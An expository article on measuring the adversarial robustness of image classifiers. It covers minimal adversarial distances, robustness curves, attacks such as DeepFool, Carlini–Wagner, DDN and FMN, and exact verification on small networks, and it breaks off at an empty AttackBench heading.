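# Minimal adversarial distances and extreme-value robustness scores such as CLEVER

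## What is a minimal adversarial distance, and how does it differ from accuracy at a fixed radius?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern classifiers do well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can often cause a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the right answer under such changes.

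The two common measures of robustness are accuracy at a fixed radius and minimal adversarial distance. The first is the share of test pictures on which no change up to a chosen size causes an error. The second is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction for a given picture. Exact methods for computing this distance do not scale to large networks, so people use substitutes. These include the distances that attacks find, the distances that proofs guarantee, and statistical estimates such as CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

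### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If a picture scores 4.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "ship", the prediction is cat. The margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, so it is 2.5 against dog and 6.1 against ship. The prediction flips when a change to the picture pushes one of these margins below zero.

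The robustness of a prediction depends on both the size of its margin and how fast that margin falls as the picture changes. The size alone is not enough, because multiplying every score by ten would make every margin ten times larger without affecting the predictions or the changes to the picture that alter them. The gradient of the margin describes how fast the margin changes. It is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the margin rises or falls when that number alone changes slightly.

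"Size of a change" needs a definition too. A norm turns a list of changes into a single number, and four norms are in common use. Take a change of 0.3 to one input number and −0.4 to another:

- The l0 norm counts the numbers that changed, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, here 0.7.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, here 0.5.
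- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.

The same change to a high-dimensional image can have very different sizes under the l-infinity and l2 norms. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l-infinity size of about 0.031 and an l2 size of about 1.74. A distance therefore means very little unless its norm is also given.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wrote down the minimal adversarial distance in what is now its usual form. For an input x and a change δ,

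distance(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the predicted class of x + δ differs from the predicted class of x.

The exact definition varies between papers. Some definitions require x + δ to remain a valid picture, with every number between 0 and 1. Some require a *wrong* prediction, while others require only a *different* one, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The two requirements are equivalent for a picture that the classifier gets right. If the classifier already gets the picture wrong, the distance to a wrong prediction is zero, because no change is necessary.

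### The linear case, where the distance is exact

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In an example with two inputs and two classes, the margin has weights (3, 4) and equals 2.5 at the starting point. The margin's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so moving in a given direction changes the margin at the same rate from any point.

In l2, the margin falls fastest directly against the gradient. Each unit of length in that direction lowers it by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The corresponding change, (−0.3, −0.4), lowers the margin by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. This produces an exact tie between the classes, and any further move in that direction flips the prediction. In l-infinity, both inputs can change by the full allowance at once, so each unit of size lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 2.5 / 7, about 0.357. In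 l1, the most effective change uses the whole allowance on the input with the larger weight, so the distance is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

In each case the distance is the margin divided by the *dual norm* of the weights, which is the most that a change of size one can reduce the margin. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove the formula in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They first use Hölder's inequality to show that a change δ moves the margin by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of the weights, so no change smaller than the claimed distance can bring the margin to zero. They then construct a change of exactly that size that brings the margin to zero.

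With more than two classes, we compute this ratio for every class other than the predicted one and take the smallest. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 2.5 below the predicted class is at distance 0.5 if the gap shrinks by 5 per unit of l2 distance, while a class that scores only 2 below is at distance 1 if its gap shrinks by 2 per unit.

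Deep networks have no such formula, because their gradient changes with the input. Dividing the margin by the size of the gradient at the original input gives an estimate that may be too high or too low. Researchers therefore usually run a minimum-norm attack, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

### Accuracy at a fixed radius

Most published comparisons of robust classifiers report robust accuracy rather than distances. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every allowed change up to a fixed size, called the radius. The best-known source of these figures is RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). For CIFAR-10, it uses a radius of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the l-infinity radius is 4/255. The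 leading CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 paper correctly classified 92.23% of unaltered test images and 66.58% under attack at 8/255.

The attack behind these figures is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The first two follow gradients with automatically adjusted step sizes. One is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error, and the other works on a ratio of score differences that rescaling the scores does not change. The third searches for small changes that lead to chosen wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the previous ones failed, and an image counts as robust if all four fail.

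Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier papers, on the understanding that changes of that size should not alter an image's true class. This requirement rules out very large radii but does not explain the choice of 8/255. Risse and colleagues searched the literature for reasons behind the customary values and found none. They also measured the distance between images of different classes. The closest such pair among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.27 apart in l-infinity, more than eight times the customary radius. In a collection of German traffic signs the figure was only 0.07, so a radius that makes sense for one dataset can be far too large for another. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is already too large, reporting that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that radius. This matters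 for attacks in practice, but a detector is a separate defence, and its success does not make the classifier itself more robust.

The choice would matter less if it left the ranking of models alone. Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks, identical in architecture, at three l-infinity radii. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
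|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at radius 1/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported only one radius could have recommended or dismissed it, depending on the radius. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one radius.

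Newer and larger models show the same effect. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models with AutoAttack over a range of radii. In l2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, and in l-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The paper observed only one l-infinity case in which two models swapped order beyond the standard radius, so most of the reordering in that norm must happen at smaller radii.

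### The robustness curve

Plotting robust accuracy against the radius avoids this problem. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, although they plotted the error (one minus the robust accuracy). The accuracy curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and never rises as the radius grows.

The curve and the minimal adversarial distances contain the same information. The height of the curve at a given radius is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than that radius. For example, five images might have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, where the first distance is 0 because the classifier gets that image wrong without any perturbation. The curve then starts at 80% and drops to 60% at radius 0.2, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 0.9, and zero at 3.0.

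The usual summary numbers can all be read off this staircase:

- Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is one point on it, 40%. The image at exactly 0.5 fails, because a change of that size is allowed.
- The median distance is the radius at which the curve crosses one half. Here it drops from 60% to 40% at 0.5, so the median is 0.5.
- The mean distance is the area under the curve. The strips are 0.8 × 0.2, 0.6 × 0.3, 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 2.1, which add up to 0.92. The direct average, 4.6 / 5, is the same.

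The last identity holds only if misclassified inputs count as zero. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training classifiers for large guaranteed distances, uses this convention. Averaging over only the correctly classified images gives 4.6 / 4 = 1.15 for the same classifier, so published means are comparable only if they treat errors the same way. The mean also depends heavily on the most robust image, which contributes 0.6 of the 0.92.

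*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers report an attack's success rate at a fixed radius and others report the median size of the changes it finds, which makes their results hard to compare. The success rate is the height of the curve at a chosen radius, while the median size is the radius at which the curve reaches a chosen height. Calculating one from the other requires the rest of the curve.

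Once the minimal distances are known, plotting the whole curve of accuracy against radius takes almost no extra computation. As Carlini and colleagues explain, one sorts the distances and counts how many exceed each radius. An attack that works at a fixed radius needs a separate run for every point on the curve. It can also produce distances if one searches for the smallest radius at which it succeeds on each image, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, something is wrong with the attack, since a large enough change can turn any picture into a picture of something else. They also note that an l-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that radius.

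Plotting accuracy against radius avoids having to choose a single radius, but the curve still depends on the norm. For a linear classifier with two classes, the norm hardly matters, because switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve along the radius axis. Göpfert and colleagues show that when the decision boundary is curved, the norm can also change the curve's shape. They place points on both sides of a parabola, all at l2 distance 1 from it. The l2 curve falls from one to zero in a single step, while the l1 and l-infinity curves for the same points and classifier fall gradually.

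### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. If a change of size 0.8 alters the prediction, the smallest such change has size 0.8 or less. This holds however the change was found, and a single run of the classifier can confirm that it alters the prediction.

The bound can be very loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same small network for handwritten digits and averaged the size of the change relative to the size of the image. Their own attack, DeepFool, gave 0.20, an older and slower optimisation method gave 0.25, and a one-step gradient attack gave 1.0. The one-step attack was at a disadvantage because it used the same step size for every image. Still, a reader who saw only its result would overestimate the network's robustness by a factor of at least five.

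A security guarantee needs a lower bound, a value that the distance cannot fall below, because it has to rule out every smaller change, including those nobody has tried. In the linear case the lower and upper bounds are equal, since Hölder's inequality rules out anything smaller and the explicit change attains the value. For deep networks there is usually a gap. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known exact method avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case. Proofs do exist for some networks, though each covers only the inputs it was run on. Croce and colleagues note that the resulting bounds often fall far short of the true robustness, which is why RobustBench reports only the results of attacks.

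Suppose the true distance for some image is 0.3, an attack has found an adversarial example at 0.8, and a proof guarantees 0.1. Someone who mistakes 0.8 for a safe radius will trust the classifier against changes of size 0.5, although a change of size 0.3 can fool it. Relying on 0.1 is safe but pessimistic. The same mistake can affect comparisons between models. If attacks find a distance of 0.8 on one model and 0.6 on another, the first may be more robust, or the attack may have worked badly on it. We can tell which is more robust only when one model's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

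A successful attack at radius 0.5 proves that the minimal adversarial distance is at most 0.5, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is larger. AutoAttack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. CLEVER produces neither an adversarial example nor a proof. Weng and colleagues designed it to estimate a lower bound on the distance, but the estimate can exceed the true distance.

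## How do attacks search for the smallest perturbation?

For an input x that the classifier gets right, a minimum-norm attack tries to solve the following problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to x + δ having a wrong predicted class and every number in x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest perturbation is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, ignoring limits on pixel values. Neural networks have no such closed-form answer, as Scionis and colleagues note, so attacks approach one in steps. Matyasko and Chau (2021) explain in *PDPGD* that the problem is hard because the predicted class changes in jumps, which leaves it without a useful gradient, and because the set of misclassified inputs is non-convex, which means that its edge can bend in and out. A search can therefore settle on a boundary point that is closer to the original input than its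 neighbours are but is not the closest of all.

An attack can easily avoid the jump by following the margin instead of the label. The margin here is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and it has a gradient almost everywhere.

Keeping δ small and the answer wrong at the same time is harder. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with fixed-radius attacks, which only have to keep δ inside a ball and can do so by shrinking δ whenever it gets too long. No comparably simple operation moves a point into the misclassified region. The attacks below differ mainly in how they handle the misclassification constraint.

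### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear, solves the linear problem exactly, moves to the solution, and repeats from there. With two classes and the l2 norm, one step from the current point x is

x ← x − g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²,

where g is the margin and ∇g its gradient. The length of the step is |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖, the linear formula for the distance. The search stops as soon as the prediction changes.

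As a one-dimensional example, let the margin be g(x) = x² − 1 and start at x = 3. The slope at x is 2x, and the nearest boundary point is x = 1, at distance 2.

| Step | x | g(x) | Slope | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1.778 | 3.333 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.133 | 0.284 | 2.267 | 1.008 |

The first step alone would give a distance of 1.333, a third too low, because the slope flattens on the way to the boundary. Recomputing the slope at each new point corrects the error.

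This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. In this example, x approaches 1 without crossing it, so the prediction never flips. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final change by 1.02. After three steps the total change is 1.992, and the extra 2% makes it 2.032, which puts x at 0.968, where the margin is negative. The reported distance is then 1.6% too high.

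Newton's method can do much worse from other starting points. At x = 0.1 the same function equals −0.99, which gives the other class, and its slope is only 0.2. The first step is therefore 4.95 long and lands at 5.05, where the prediction is different. DeepFool stops there and returns a distance of about 5, although the boundary at x = 1 was only 0.9 away. Matyasko and Chau note more generally that DeepFool never explicitly minimises the norm and stops at its first success. They add that it does not enforce the limits on pixel values.

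With many inputs, setting the margin to zero gives one equation in thousands of unknowns, and a whole surface of points satisfies it. Newton's method moves towards some point on that surface by taking the shortest route to the linearised boundary at each step, but the end point may not be the closest one to the original input. For example, suppose the margin is b − a² for two inputs, a and b, and the search starts at (0, 2). The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool goes straight down and reaches the boundary at (0, 0) in one step of length 2. The nearest boundary points are at about (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5), only 1.32 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their search is greedy and may miss the optimum, but they report that the changes it finds are very small in practice.

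With more than two classes, DeepFool linearises the margin against every rival class at each step and moves towards the nearest linearised boundary. For other norms, it replaces the l2 norm of the gradient with the dual norm. In l-infinity, for example, every input value moves by the same amount.

The original DeepFool experiments covered six networks, and the attack usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change was 2.3% of the size of the image, compared with 12% for a one-step gradient attack. An older attack by Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4%, but it took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the one-step attack took 0.18. On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool averaged 0.19% and the one-step attack averaged 4.7%.

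The DeepFool paper also shows how overestimating the smallest perturbation can distort a conclusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on adversarial examples from a one-step attack, then measured its robustness with both that attack and DeepFool. The one-step attack exaggerated the effect of the training. It also failed to detect a loss of robustness that DeepFool found after the first pass through the data.

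### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

A classic way to handle an awkward constraint is to turn it into a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues had already done this for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked out a much stronger version, usually known as the C&W attack. In its l2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(margin, 0).

The first term favours small changes. The second charges for every unit by which the classifier still prefers the right answer, and it vanishes once the prediction flips. The weight c sets the balance between them. (The original version aims at a chosen wrong class, so its penalty compares that class's score with the highest of the others.)

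The one-dimensional example shows why c matters. From x = 3, the sum is smallest at x = 3/(1 + c) as long as c is below 2. With c = 1, the search stops at 1.5, where the classifier is still right. With c = 2, it reaches the boundary at 1. In theory, any larger c gives the same answer here. In a real network, however, a large c makes the first steps head for whichever misclassified region is easiest to reach, largely regardless of distance. On a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found larger changes.

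The full procedure is:

1. Choose a value of c.
2. Write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so w can take any value and the limits on pixel values take care of themselves.
3. Run up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent on w.
4. If the result is misclassified, try a smaller c; otherwise try a larger one. Repeat, halving the range each time, and keep the closest adversarial example.

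Carlini and Wagner also restart the search from random points near the original image. This helps in the parabola example, where a search that starts exactly at (0, 2) never leaves the vertical line through that point because the gradient has no horizontal component there. A search that starts slightly to one side can move towards the nearer boundary points.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven forms of the penalty, and the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had favoured. In their measurements, the gradient of cross-entropy grows from about 2⁻²⁰ near a confidently classified image to about 2⁻¹ near the boundary, so a weight big enough to start the search moving is far too big by the end. Penalties based on differences between raw scores change much more evenly.

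The l1, l0 and l-infinity norms are hard to minimise by gradient descent because they have kinks or jumps. The gradient of the l-infinity norm, for instance, depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows, then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. For l0, they run the l2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack no longer finds an adversarial example.

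Carlini and Wagner used these attacks to break defensive distillation, a prominent defence that trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the C&W attacks succeeded on every image. Distillation had made the network's raw scores roughly 80 times larger, which pushed the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Attacks that relied on those gradients failed, but the C&W attacks used the raw scores, which still gave a usable direction. Distillation increased the average l2 distance the attacks needed only from 1.36 to 1.7 on digits and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

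Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with average l2 distances of 1.36 versus 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 versus 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 versus 0.91 on ImageNet. However, their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

### Decoupled direction and norm

Most of that cost comes from the search for c. When Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the C&W attack on MNIST, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. No single value could serve them all. Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty weight. It keeps a current radius ε and adjusts it according to one yes-or-no fact: whether the current point is misclassified. Each step goes as follows:

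1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a fixed length α, and add it to δ. This sets the direction.
2. If the current point is misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to have length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to the allowed range.

The attack returns the closest misclassified point it has visited. Scaling the gradient in step 1 removes the problem that the C&W paper reported with cross-entropy, because the step then depends only on the gradient's direction.

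In the one-dimensional example, with γ = 0.05 and a starting radius of 1, the radius grows for 15 steps to 2.079, which puts x just past the boundary. It then shrinks to 1.975, which is too small, and grows back to 2.074. Each such pair of steps multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radii slowly decrease. After 45 steps the radius is 2.002, close to the true distance of 2.

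Rony and colleagues compared the three attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average l2 distance over successful attacks, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.97 (98) | 0.180 (25) | 0.380 (41) |
| C&W | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
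| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of C&W on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, DDN took less than 10 minutes, while C&W took more than 35 hours.

DeepFool performs much better in these figures than in Carlini and Wagner's. On CIFAR-10 its distances are 16% larger than those of the C&W attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner found them five times as large. On ImageNet they are smaller than C&W's. Both papers used the same network designs, so differences in implementation and settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Each paper also tested its own new attack against older ones. AttackBench, a later benchmark, makes such comparisons fairer by giving every attack the same limit on passes through the network.

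However, DeepFool found no adversarial example for a quarter of the MNIST images in this study, and it did badly on adversarially trained networks. On one such MNIST network, its average distance was 4.96, compared with 2.08 for C&W and 1.84 for DDN. The network's robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.5 is 93.1% when computed from DeepFool's distances, 73.0% from C&W's and 69.9% from DDN's. Taking the smallest of the three distances for each image lowers this to 67.3%. About 26% of all the images would therefore be counted as robust if only DeepFool were used, even though another attack succeeds on them within that radius.

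### Fast minimum-norm

DDN works only in l2. Rescaling δ to exactly the current radius restricts the search, which causes problems in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity with an attack called fast minimum-norm (FMN). FMN requires only that δ be no longer than the radius, and it uses the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

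Each step first updates the radius ε:

- If the search has not yet found an adversarial example, ε ← ‖δ‖ + margin / (dual norm of the gradient). This is the distance already covered plus the linear estimate of what remains.
- If the current point is misclassified, ε ← ε(1 − γ), or the smallest successful distance so far if that is lower.
- If the current point is classified correctly but an earlier one was not, ε ← ε(1 + γ).

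It then updates the change itself:

δ ← δ − α ∇g / ‖∇g‖₂,

and pulls δ back into the ball of radius ε if it has left it. In l2 this means shortening δ, in l-infinity capping each entry, and in l0 keeping only the ε largest entries. Finally the attack clips the pixels to the allowed range.

FMN uses the same linear estimate as DeepFool. From x = 3 in the one-dimensional example, this estimate sets the first radius to 8/6, or about 1.333, the length of DeepFool's first step. Unlike DeepFool, FMN continues after its first success. It crosses back and forth over the boundary, and between crossings the δ-step can move the point sideways to a closer part of the boundary.

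Both γ and α shrink over the run, so that the swings die down. For γ the schedule over K steps is

γₖ = γ_end + ½(γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The attack can also start from an image of another class. In that case it first runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to find the boundary. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes the attack's settings and starts with an unlimited radius, so that the early steps can explore freely.

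Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. They compared it with C&W, DDN and two attacks that move along the decision boundary. Fast adaptive boundary (FAB) repeatedly projects onto a linearised boundary while pulling back towards the original image. Brendel and Bethge's attack (BB) starts from an image that is already misclassified and follows the boundary inwards. They left out DeepFool, which they describe as fast but not competitive in the distances it finds. The table shows results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with each attack's settings tuned separately for every image. The last two columns are for l2, and an attack counts as converged once it is within 10% of its result after 1,000 queries.

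| Attack | Median l1 | Median l2 | Median l-infinity | Queries to converge | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 4.79 | 0.66 | 0.033 | 18 | 84 |
| C&W | – | 0.67 | – | 67 | 26 |
| BB | 3.75 | 0.63 | 0.032 | 22 | 27 |
| DDN | – | 0.64 | – | 13 | 24 |
| FMN | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.032 | 28 | 25 |

FMN's clearest advantage is in l1, where its median distance is 19% below that of the next best attack. In l2 and l-infinity, the better attacks find nearly equal distances. FMN did worse in some comparisons, such as on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, where its median l2 distance was 0.94 and DDN's was 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks.

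On two ImageNet networks, FMN was at least as successful as projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-radius attack, at every radius tested. At an l2 radius of 0.15, for instance, it fooled one network on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for projected gradient descent. In this test, searching for the smallest change did not make the attack weaker at a given radius.

### Later attacks and current practice

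Several newer attacks use the penalty again but adjust its weight during the run. ALMA, introduced by Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, raises the weight after each step that leaves the input correctly classified and lowers it after each step that leaves it misclassified. It smooths these changes to keep the weight from spiking. ALMA also works with measures of visual difference that are not norms.

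Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attacks also update δ and the weight together, as a two-player game in which the update to δ lowers the combined objective and the update to the weight raises it. For norms with kinks, the PDPGD version adds a separate step that handles the norm without its gradient.

The l0 distance counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation. The attack also removes changes below a threshold, which it adjusts as it runs.

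These solvers have largely replaced the older ones in recent evaluations. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of attacks that includes FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, the two primal-dual attacks and a minimum-norm form of APGD, the gradient method inside AutoAttack. The pool doesn't include DeepFool or C&W. Their selection procedure, which favours attacks that add the most per query, chose FMN for l0, l1 and l-infinity. For l2 it chose ALMA, one primal-dual attack and the APGD variant, but not DDN or FMN.

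Outside such pools, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared FMN with two fixed-radius l1 attacks, APGD and SLIDE. On an ImageNet vision transformer with an l1 radius of 20, FMN succeeded on 76.0% of images, SLIDE on 71.1% and APGD on 63.5%. On CIFAR-10 networks, the success rates of FMN and APGD were within about half a percentage point of each other.

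## How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

Comparing attacks shows which one finds smaller changes, but all of them could still be far from the true minimum. Researchers can measure this gap on very small networks, where they can compute the minimal adversarial distance exactly. On larger networks, they can only compare each attack with the best result from any available attack.

### Exact distances on small networks

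*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measures how much larger the C&W attack's distances are than the true minimum. It uses Reluplex, a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either returns an adversarial example within that radius or proves that none exists. The search starts with zero as the lower bound and C&W's distance as the upper bound, then runs Reluplex at radii between them. Each adversarial example lowers the upper bound, and each proof raises the lower bound. The search stops when the bounds are less than 0.001 apart.

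The network had 24 hidden units in each layer and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. For each of ten digits, the researchers looked for the smallest change that leads to each of the nine wrong classes, 90 problems in all. They repeated this for two norms and for an adversarially trained copy of the network. Reluplex often ran out of time, so the table covers only the problems it finished.

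| Network and norm | Finished | Average C&W distance | Average exact distance | Average gap per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the standard network in l1, Reluplex finished only six problems, too few to support a conclusion.

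Some individual gaps were much larger than the averages. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact l-infinity distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target class. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and converged to a more distant one. It found the nearest one if it started a small step in the right direction, but starting with random steps did not help much, so random restarts do not reliably fix this kind of failure.

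The 11.6% gap may not hold for the problems Reluplex didn't finish, which may well be harder for the attack too. On the standard network in l-infinity, C&W's average distance was 0.042 for the finished problems but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished the ones with a nearby adversarial example.

The attack did better at comparing the two networks. On the 35 l-infinity problems that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by C&W rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both networks' distances by similar proportions, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. Adversarial training reduced the exact distance in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

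### Why exact methods do not reach large models

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found exact distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method suits networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input x if it is positive and zero otherwise. If x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the following constraints describe the output y exactly:

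y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal x, and setting a to 0 forces y to be zero. Once a is fixed for every unit, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the closest adversarial example in l1 or l-infinity. However, each unit doubles the number of combinations, so 60 units have about 10¹⁸. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

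Many units never switch between zero and positive output when the input changes slightly, and those units need no variable. The number of units that might switch affects the running time more than the total number does. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, one MNIST network had 48,064 ReLUs, of which only about 312 might switch, and checking an image took 46 seconds on average. Another had 500 ReLUs, of which about 298 might switch, and took 312 seconds. Training also affects the running time. Of two networks with the same 4,804-unit design, the one trained to make robustness easy to prove took 3.5 seconds and the other took 136.

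These times are for deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. Finding the minimal distance is harder, because without a radius the input can be any possible picture, and far fewer units are certain not to switch between active and inactive. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that finding minimal l1 distances was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks. A binary search over radii can narrow down the distance instead, but each radius requires another run.

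Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for 100 MNIST images on small networks and compared them with the lower bounds that faster methods can certify. In l-infinity, the best certified bound was less than half the true distance, and the gap widened with depth. C&W's average gap was much smaller, at 12%, though the networks were different.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But this network had been trained for provable robustness, and it classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on an accurate classifier of the same size.

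Exact answers at a fixed radius also show how many adversarial examples an attack misses. The table compares results from projected gradient descent (PGD) with the exact robust accuracy of four MNIST networks. The networks have the same design, but each was trained for a different radius.

| l-infinity radius | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
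| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD most often failed to find an existing adversarial example when the image's minimal adversarial distance was just below the radius. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of starting points that lead to an adversarial example in such cases. They point out that one could train a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the radius, and it would look robust when tested with PGD even though it wasn't.

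### AttackBench and the attack frontier

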